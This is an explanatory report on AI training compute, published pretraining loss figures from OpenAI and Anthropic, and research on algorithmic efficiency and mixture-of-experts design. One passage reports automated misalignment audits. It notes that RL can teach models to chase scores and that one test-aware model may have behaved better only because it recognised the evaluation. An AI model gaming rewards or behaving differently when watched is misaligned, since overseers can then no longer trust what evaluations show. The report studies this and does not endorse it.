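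Some commentators concluded that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. They could also cite xAI's Grok 4, which took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP according to *AI in 2025* but was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology instead attributes Grok 4's performance to xAI spending heavily on compute without matching its rivals' algorithms.

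Epoch and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued instead that developers had only postponed larger runs because chips were scarce and RL offered cheaper gains for the time being. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months, and Epoch expected that tripling it would soon take nearly as much compute as tripling the whole budget. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

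### Memory and the price of running large models

A developer with enough chips to train a larger model must also be able to run it. The chips' memory must hold the model's parameters and a record of every conversation in progress, which grows with each token. A model with 4 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill the memory of 50 H100s. Nvidia sold H100s mostly in servers of eight, so the parameters alone would spread across seven servers. Links between servers are much slower than links within one, so the operator has to accept slow answers or idle chips, and either one raises the price.

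*AI in 2025* argues that this is why it wasn't worth serving a model of about that size in 2025, or turning one into a reasoning model. Newer systems link more memory. One Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, has about 13 terabytes, enough to hold three copies of the same parameters. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, such racks could in principle run a model of 40 trillion parameters, but at a higher cost than developers are willing to pay. Elon Musk has said that xAI is training models of 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters.

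Epoch built an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when each carries 262,000 tokens of stored context. By that measure, one Nvidia GB300, a Blackwell chip, equals eight of the older H200s, although it does only about two and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic as one H200. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) also reports a check on a real model, Kimi K3, in which the GB300 reached only about half of the calculated throughput.

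The limit on model size also limits training compute. In the formula 6 × P × D, a developer that can't afford to serve more parameters (P) can raise training compute only by training on more tokens (D), and each extra token improves a model of fixed size a little less.

### Anthropic's disclosure and the evidence from 2026

OpenAI's loss figures show that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved a great deal by GPT-6.2. This is evidence against the claim that pretraining had stopped producing gains. It does not settle Epoch's prediction about GPT-6, because either a better training recipe or a larger training run can lower the loss.

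Evidence from Anthropic points towards better training recipes as a source of progress. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Some models used far less, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 also reported. The figure includes RL, according to a clarification on X cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Most of these models therefore took less than a quarter of the compute that outsiders attribute to GPT-4.5, which was released nearly two years earlier. Anthropic found many of the remaining gains from pretraining without a larger run, though those who expected a return to larger runs were right that such gains existed.

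In March 2025, Willison (2025) posted a correction from Anthropic, which said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

Vladimir Nesov's revised guess for the Claude Opus 4 series shows how an estimate based on price can go wrong. He had inferred from Anthropic's prices and profit margins that the models had about 650 billion active parameters. Assuming 120 training tokens per parameter, he estimated 78 trillion tokens and about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Kaplan's post, he lowered the size to about 450 billion and the ratio to 60, which gives 27 trillion tokens and about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. He lowered the size because he now assumes that Anthropic's chips run at lower utilisation when serving users, so each operation costs more and the same price covers fewer parameters. The number of training tokens also depends on size, so the 30% cut in size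 alone halves the compute estimate, and halving the ratio halves it again. His hardware estimate only halved, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because he also switched from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic.

Kaplan's statement covers most models but not all. Nesov thinks Claude Mythos and Claude Fable used more than 10^26 FLOP, and Opus 5.5 probably did too. He guesses that the run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Distillation complicates these estimates. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5, and if so, the compute for its own training run understates the total used to produce it. In 2025 Epoch asked whether the compute for a larger model that generates training data should count towards the smaller model trained on that data, and researchers have not agreed on an answer.

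A run of 10^26 FLOP also costs little compared with Anthropic's compute spending. On H100s at 40% utilisation it takes about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), from the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and that 27% of this went to serving paying customers. The remaining $6.5 billion covered training, research, free users and other uses, and would have paid for more than 40 such runs. Most of that money must have gone to something other than the final training of released models.

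The disclosure affects any study that compares models by their estimated compute. Overestimates distort the growth rate if the error grows over time, but not if every estimate is too high by the same factor. Suppose a study puts two successive models at 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the second really took 7 × 10^25. Compute then grew 2.3-fold instead of tenfold, and some of the gains attributed to compute came from data, algorithms or architecture. Some estimates are derived from benchmark scores, so a study that uses them to relate compute to benchmarks is partly comparing the scores with themselves. Epoch advises researchers to leave these estimates out. Kaplan gave an upper limit for most of the models, so researchers can cap their estimates for those but still can't replace them with exact figures.

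### Growth in the supply of chips

According to the latest figure from Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new, it grew about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown in the data, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, are counted.

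At 2.5-fold growth a year, capacity takes about five years to increase a hundredfold. A developer that wanted a hundredfold increase every two years would need ten times as much capacity each year, which You considers unrealistic. A single company can outpace the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s by Epoch AI's central estimate. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed half of its chips at the start of that year and 10 to 25% at the end. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the leading developers still have room to expand their share.

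The capacity to run models has grown faster than the capacity to train them. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the number of agent requests that all AI chips sold to date could serve grew 4.6-fold, while their 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied nearly three-quarters of the serving capacity. Epoch expects serving capacity per chip to rise about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to Rubin, after an eightfold rise from the H200 to the GB300.

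## Pretraining loss figures published by OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic

Compute estimates give outsiders a rough idea of what went into a base model, but not how good it is. Pretraining loss measures that directly, but the leading developers kept their figures secret until November 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay in which Jakub Pachocki released the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Microsoft then published one figure, and Anthropic published a series of its own on 4 December.

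Pachocki published the figures to support his proposal that developers agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that none of them would cross until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss alone would make a poor limit because it misses much of what makes models capable. Their policy disagreement is largely about how much of each generation's improvement came from pretraining.

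### OpenAI's test on its own code

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it holds out of the training data, according to the Hindustan Times. Public text is a worse test because the trillions of tokens in the training data may include copies of it, and a model that has memorised them can score well. Lockwood's notes quote the GPT-4.5 team as saying that the internal code was still their best held-out data. The team joked that "a model is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

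Pachocki started the series at GPT-3.5. He considers the ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 to predict code a poor guide to their general ability, given what they were trained on.

His essay gives rounded figures for a few models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Anthropic's reply by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives more precise values. It also gives scores on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figure for Microsoft's MAI-2 comes from Mustafa Suleyman, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Microsoft ran the model on OpenAI's code with OpenAI's permission, and Suleyman said the result was "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

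| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | about 0.82 | – |
| MAI-2 (Microsoft) | reported November 2026 | 0.819 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
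| OpenAI's unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a loss of L means that the model gave the correct next token a typical probability (geometric mean) of e^(−L). This is 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Probabilities multiply across tokens, so the difference compounds. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the drop from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 makes the correct passage e^(100 × 0.143), or about 1.6 million, times as probable, provided that both models split the code into the same tokens.

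### Three flat years and a steep fall

OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then, except for GPT-4.5, hardly moved for almost three years. Mowshowitz sees little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out at the end of 2025.

Capability rose quickly during the same period. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

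That probably understates the pretraining research of those years, because loss does not measure cost. GPT-4o matched GPT-4's loss at a much lower price, so some of the research seems to have gone into getting the same quality from a cheaper network. The chip shortage and the cheaper gains from RL also help explain why loss stayed flat.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines. METR's range is four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article from the Swedish technology site Techkoll. A wide range is to be expected because all the models after the break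 came out within about ten months.

Most of the fall in loss came after GPT-5.5. That model's loss was similar to GPT-4.5's, so around 0.88, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761. If GPT-5.5 had a new base model, as press reports claimed, it only matched the loss of one that OpenAI had released more than a year earlier.

Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. He adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. He does not say how much of the fall came from research and how much from compute. Anthropic's compute disclosure shows that a developer can improve a great deal without a very large run, but it does not show how OpenAI achieved the fall.

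### Anthropic's series

机器之心 also reports Anthropic's pretraining losses since its first Claude model, including three unreleased models. The article dates Fable 5.1 to August and Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released them on 1 September and 9 November.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 | – |
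| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
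| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but the companies use different test data, so only the changes within each series are meaningful. If Anthropic's loss of 0.237 were interpreted in the same way as OpenAI's figures, it would mean that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 79%. Anthropic's test text is therefore most likely easier to predict.

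The figures only partly support 机器之心's description of Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. Loss fell by about 0.027 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by about 0.025 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, although that average would hide any break between the two. Over the seven months from Mythos Preview in April to Fable 5.2 in November, the rate was about 0.022 a year. It rises to roughly 0.043 a year only if the unreleased November model is the end point. But Anthropic must have had unreleased models in earlier years too, and a chart that shows them only at the end exaggerates the recent trend. Cotra and Denain avoided this problem by leaving OpenAI's unreleased model out of their fit. METR sees a faster fall in Anthropic's loss in 2026, but a less clear one than in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat.

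The figures also help show which models share a base. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 have the same loss, and if they have the same base, Anthropic did not cut the price of Fable 5 by shrinking the network. Fable 5.1's loss is only 0.002 lower than Fable 5's, which continued pretraining on newer text could explain. The unreleased August model may be an early version of Fable 5.2, which came out in November with almost the same loss and an AECI score 3.6 points higher. These matches are only suggestive, because two separately trained networks can have the same loss.

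### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

A benchmark score reflects everything a developer did to a model, from pretraining to RL, and how long the model may reason before it answers. When the score rises between two releases, outsiders cannot tell which of these caused the increase. Kaplan avoided this problem by comparing models with nearly equal pretraining loss. If their base models are equally good, the difference in their scores must come from something after pretraining.

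Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have practically the same loss, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140 in IT之家's rounded figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also have nearly the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), but their scores rose by 22 points in about a year, from 127 to 142.5 to 149.

Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o was a reasoning model, so the difference between them comes mainly from pretraining. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. o1 gained 15.5 points from reasoning training on a base no better than GPT-4o's. Kaplan concludes from these figures that a policy limiting loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

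The comparisons show that gains after pretraining were large, but not how much each later step contributed. Two base models with equal loss on one test can differ in other ways, for example in their knowledge of medicine or of languages other than English. Developers also change more than the RL between releases, and a reasoning model's score depends on how much text it is allowed to write.

A given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed number of points. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the score rose by about 3.6 points for each 0.01 fall in loss. At that rate, the drop of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, but the score rose by only 27, even though OpenAI had another year and a half to improve its RL. A point may represent a different amount of progress at different ends of the scale. Anthropic also tested OpenAI's models in their public settings and Claude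 in its best internal settings, so comparisons between the two companies' scores are less reliable than comparisons within one company.

### Whether new abilities come from lower loss

Pachocki distinguishes between creating a model's abilities and drawing them out, and gives pretraining the leading role. In his account, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of 0.99, and GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought at 0.91, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. He reports that models became far more capable in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began to solve them one after another.

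Kaplan accepts part of this. He calls loss an "excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and considers it a much better guide to capability than total training compute. Pachocki accepts that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering loss, because loss is measured by having the model predict each next token immediately, without reasoning first. They disagree about whether RL created o1's abilities or drew out ones its base model already had.

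Comparing models with equal loss cannot settle this, because both men agree that RL raises the scores of a given base model. A better test would be to apply the same RL to several base models with different losses. If the weak ones gained as much as the strong ones, that would be evidence against Pachocki's view.

Anthropic's closest comparison covers Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which went through post-training at the same time. Kaplan compares their behaviour, not how much they gained from RL. In automated audits they scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 respectively for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, so the models with larger bases behaved better. Kaplan infers that a cap on pretraining could be counterproductive, since developers might respond with very intensive RL on small bases, and badly designed RL tasks can teach a model to chase scores. He calls the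 evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the test.

Pachocki's mathematical example has a similar weakness. Mowshowitz does not doubt the account but points out that everything about the models improves over time, so the lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematics. Pachocki does not compare the model with one that had the same RL and a higher loss.

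Pachocki also assigned abilities to loss levels after the models had shown them. He acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, made the same point about the chart. Pachocki's one forecast is that further transformative abilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If loss continues to fall at the rate Cotra and Denain estimated, OpenAI's unreleased model at 0.732 is about two and a half to four months from that range. But Pachocki does not know what the abilities will be, so almost any notable advance in 2027 would fit the forecast.

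METR found no break in the ECI or in its own index, the MCI, to match the sevenfold acceleration in loss, although there should have been one if lower loss translated directly into ability. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an explanation on 5 December 2026, as Techkoll reported. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, and most benchmarks let them write as much as they need, so a model with a mediocre base can make up for it by reasoning at greater length. On this view, OpenAI's gains came mainly from better use of long reasoning until late 2025 and more from better bases in 2026, while the indices rose steadily throughout. The idea fits the data, but METR presents it as a hypothesis in a research note that had less review than its usual reports.

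The blogger nostalgebraist gives reasoning RL a larger role in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. He notes that the ECI scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company had one such acceleration, as one would expect if Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning RL later. The loss figures support him on OpenAI, whose loss was flat when its scores accelerated, so pretraining cannot explain the change. Anthropic's case is less clear because its loss was also falling when its scores accelerated.

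### Problems with loss as a measure

Different tokenizers can give different losses for equally good predictions. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If a tokenizer splits the same code into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, so the average loss per token goes up. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would correspond to about 0.96 in GPT-4o's tokens. GPT-4o would then have improved on GPT-4 by about 0.05 instead of 0.006, and the tokenizer change would explain part of the flat stretch in the chart.

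The 2026 fall is harder to explain this way. To lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.761 without better prediction, a new tokenizer would have to split the code into about 19% more tokens, and OpenAI would have to accept the extra computation. Suleyman proposes bits per byte for comparisons between companies. It divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, so the number of tokens no longer matters.

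Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. The size of the test is probably not the main problem, because every model predicts the same code, so an unusually easy or difficult passage affects all of them and largely cancels out in comparisons.

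A bigger limitation is that the test consists only of one company's code. Pachocki's reason for leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3 shows that the result depends on what a model was trained on as well as how good it is. A developer that raised the share of code in its pretraining data would lower its model's loss on this test without improving the model's knowledge of history or medicine. Developers compete hard on programming, so this could explain part of the 2026 fall. Code written by AI could also distort the result. If the snapshot contains code from OpenAI's own models, newer models trained on similar output would predict it more easily.

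Microsoft's MAI-2 reached a loss of 0.819 on the same code, well below GPT-4.5's, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's low loss came from the test accidentally leaking into its training data. The data mix could still have had an effect, because Microsoft may have favoured code too.

The unknown floor depends on how much of the code is arbitrary, such as the names that programmers chose. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have removed almost half of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.6, but only a quarter if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, loss will fall more slowly but each small drop will bring a larger gain in intelligence. That may be true, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, since a large gain in ability could then accompany either a large or a small fall in loss. If the floor is 0.6, loss could keep falling at its 2026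 rate for only about ten more months from the unreleased model's 0.732.

Kaplan adds that developers could easily manipulate the measure if it became a limit. They often lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining, which reduces the loss, and a developer near the limit could postpone this to a later stage. The developer could also add a second training objective, use a method other than next-token prediction, or move some next-token training into the RL stage, after the official measurement. None of this would harm the finished product, and customers do not pay for low loss. A developer that wanted a worse score on an index such as the ECI would have to sell a worse model or lie about the result. Kaplan therefore wants to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability tests after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and independent evaluators working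 inside the companies.

The published figures date from before any such limit, so neither company had a reason to make its loss look high. Both had some reason to make it look low, because a low loss impresses customers, recruits and, in Anthropic's case, new shareholders. Each company also chose its own test data, and only Microsoft has reported a result on another company's test.

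## Training experiments on algorithms and architecture

Published loss figures show that base models have improved, but developers usually change data, compute, algorithms and architecture at the same time. Researchers can separate these causes with ablations, in which they train models that differ in only one ingredient and compare the results. They usually express the difference as an efficiency gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new method needs. If the old method takes 3 × 10^20 FLOP and the new one takes 10^20, the gain is 3×.

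### Retraining the designs of the past decade

Ho and colleagues estimated that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but their figure did not show which inventions were responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used training experiments to find out.

The team started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, a tiny version of the design behind almost all current language models. They replaced one component at a time, retuned the learning rate and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each layer instead of after it. AdamW, the usual method for adjusting parameters, was 1.67 times as efficient as an older, simpler method. A newer way of encoding each token's position gained 1.44×, and a newer activation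 function (the non-linear step inside each layer) gained 1.17×. The learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

Multiplying the gains from separately tested improvements tends to overstate their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once, the difference was 1.33×, whereas multiplying the separate results gave 3.55×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in the Model T.

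The team then went back to the LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. They trained both at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 20 or 30 million, on the same text and with the same tokenizer, and fitted a scaling law to each:

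Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

L is the loss, C the compute, and 1.9 the estimated floor for this text. Because the Transformer's exponent is larger, its loss falls faster and its advantage increases as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute should multiply its advantage by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. This is consistent with the measured gains of 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. The lower loss takes the Transformer about 27 times as much compute to reach. A "retro" Transformer built without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's, so those improvements help by roughly the same factor at every size.

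### The gain at 2023 budgets

To estimate the total gain, Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the budget of a notable model in 2023. They divided the gain into three parts:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Natural logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× | 5.86 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 1.31 | 16% |
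| All other changes | 2.6× | 0.96 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,400× | 8.13 | 100% |

The shares are in logarithms because the gains multiply. On this scale, two successive 10× gains each account for half of a 100× gain.

The rebalancing concerns how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and training tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found with their Chinchilla model that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. By Gundlach and colleagues' formulas, a developer using 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would train a model of about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens under the 2020 rule, or one of 5.8 billion parameters on about 370 billion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. The smaller model's loss would be about 0.1 lower. Following the Chinchilla rule, the developer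 could match the larger model's loss with about a quarter of the compute, which is the 3.7× gain. The calculation assumes that developers had followed the 2020 rule, but the team acknowledges that for many models nobody knows what they did.

The remaining 2.6× covers mixture of experts and the later improvements to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues did not train mixture-of-experts models, and took the 2× gain for them from other studies.

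The 3,400× figure is a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the formula 6 × P × D, and the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times as high. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would be 485× or 35,860×, even with the curves still passing through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. The LSTM's exponent is the less certain of the two, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well and hardly any time on LSTMs. The ranking of the causes is more certain than their sizes, because the change of architecture and the rebalancing account for most of the gain under every variation the team tried.

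### Gains that grow with compute

At 10^16 FLOP, the same accounting gives a total gain of perhaps 20×, less than the 32× expected from better chips over a decade of Moore's law. On these estimates, a developer with a 2023 budget gained about 170 times as much from the same inventions as a university group with a few chips.

Small tests can mislead because the gains from a new design can depend on scale. Suppose a design is only half as efficient as the standard one at 10^18 FLOP, but its relative efficiency grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, as the Transformer's did. It would be 1.2× as efficient as the standard design at 10^19 FLOP and about 17× as efficient at 10^22 FLOP, but a laboratory that tested only at 10^18 FLOP would reject it. Developers can guard against this mistake by training each candidate at several sizes and comparing how quickly performance improves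 with compute, but each additional size requires more compute.

Because of scale dependence, the measured speed of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with an LSTM, their efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, it stays at 2×, since nobody has invented anything new in the meantime. A figure for algorithmic progress therefore means little without knowing the older method.

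Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if useful ideas look better at larger scale, they also become easier to find as compute budgets grow. Even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, but in a small test, good tuning of the LSTM might hide the difference. On this view, some apparent progress in algorithms would not have happened without the growth in compute.

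### Evidence from speed competitions

The study by Gundlach and colleagues covers inventions only through 2023. Evidence on later ones comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small model as fast as possible. Contestants must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed body of text, using eight H100 chips and a model with at most about 124 million active parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The competition began in 2024 and publishes the design, training time and loss curve of every record.

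In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used Claude to sort the records by type of improvement and estimate their compute. Architecture changes contributed most. Faster software, better chip use and other savings that do not reduce the number of operations contributed only a factor of about 1.1 over the whole competition. From the original GPT-2 in 2019 to 2026, the compute needed to reach the same loss fell roughly 30-fold, or about 1.6-fold a year.

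That rate is close to the one his team's experiments imply for models of similar compute, but the agreement is partly luck. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the competition data imply a gain of 6.8× and the experiments only 2.9×. The experiments may have missed some inventions. The contestants also optimise for a single target at a single size. A learning rate tuned for exactly 124 million parameters doesn't help in training a model with 100 billion, and Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has warned that some of the winning tricks probably won't work in larger models.

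Magic, an American company that develops coding models, ran into the same problem. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) recommends the speedrun as a quick way to test ideas, but adds that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones. Magic also found that it could remove some features common to most language models without harming its large runs. Small tests can therefore lead researchers to reject good ideas or adopt useless ones.

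### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts is now the standard design for large open-weight models, and it is the largest item in the accounting above that Gundlach and colleagues did not test themselves. In each layer of an ordinary Transformer, attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts.

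The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one such design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts, plus a shared expert that processes every token. For each token, a small component called the router scores the 384 experts, and the six with the highest scores process the token. The layer then combines their outputs with that of the shared expert. Because only seven of the 385 experts process each token, they use about a fifty-fifth of the computation that all of them would. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token.

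After accounting for quality, the saving is less than fifty-five-fold, because a model with 49 billion active parameters does not learn as well as an ordinary model with 1.6 trillion. The fair comparison is with an ordinary model trained with the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at no more than 2× after reviewing several studies, some of which lacked controlled comparisons. Forethought cites two other studies, which found gains of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20 FLOP. The advantage rises with compute, so at equal budgets these two estimates would differ by much more than a factor of three. If the gain at 2023 budgets was 7× instead of 2×, the total in the table above would rise to about 12,000×, more than half of the 22,000× the team set out to explain.

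The extra parameters seem to help most with knowledge. In DeepSeek's tests of base models, V4-Pro correctly answered 55% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA Verified, while the smaller V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, answered 30%. V4-Pro also has almost four times as many active parameters, so the gap may not come from total size alone.

The experts need roughly equal work, but training does not balance it automatically. An expert that happens to do well early on receives more tokens, learns more from them and then attracts even more. Others sit idle while taking up memory, and the chips have to wait for the busiest expert. Developers used to discourage imbalance with a penalty in the training objective, but this is difficult to set correctly with hundreds of experts, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek instead gave each expert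 in its V3 model a bias, a number added to its score. The training software raises the bias of an underused expert and lowers that of an overused one, by a fixed amount each time. These adjustments can lag behind when the load changes quickly.

Arcee AI, an American start-up, used a new method to update these biases when it pretrained Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters (13 billion active), on 17 trillion tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) calls the method Soft-clamped Momentum Expert Bias Updates. The name suggests that it smooths the corrections over time and limits their size. Trinity Large finished training without any loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in loss that can ruin a run. But Arcee also used a different optimiser and a different scoring function from some earlier models, and its two smaller models had no spikes either, so the new balancing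 method may not be the reason.

DeepSeek had loss spikes while training V4. The team traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing appeared to make worse. Returning to an earlier saved copy of the model helped only for a while. The team solved the problem by clipping the extreme values and by choosing the experts for each batch with a slightly older copy of the parameters. Using the older copy slows training by about 20%, so the software does it only after a spike. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why either remedy works. An ablation on a small model would show almost no efficiency gain from either one (about 1×), although DeepSeek needed both to keep its trillion-parameter run stable.

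### Sparse attention and existing weights

In standard attention, the network compares each token with every token before it. A text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons, so a text twice as long requires four times as many. For a million tokens, each attention layer makes about 500 billion comparisons, and the chips must keep a record of all million tokens in memory.

DeepSeek-V4 reduces the computation and memory that attention requires by alternating two kinds of attention layer. The first kind compresses every four tokens into one stored entry, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. A component called the indexer scores these entries roughly, using low-precision arithmetic to save compute. In V4-Pro, each new token then attends fully to only the 1,024 entries with the highest scores. The second kind compresses every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all of the roughly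 7,800 entries that result. Both kinds also attend to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

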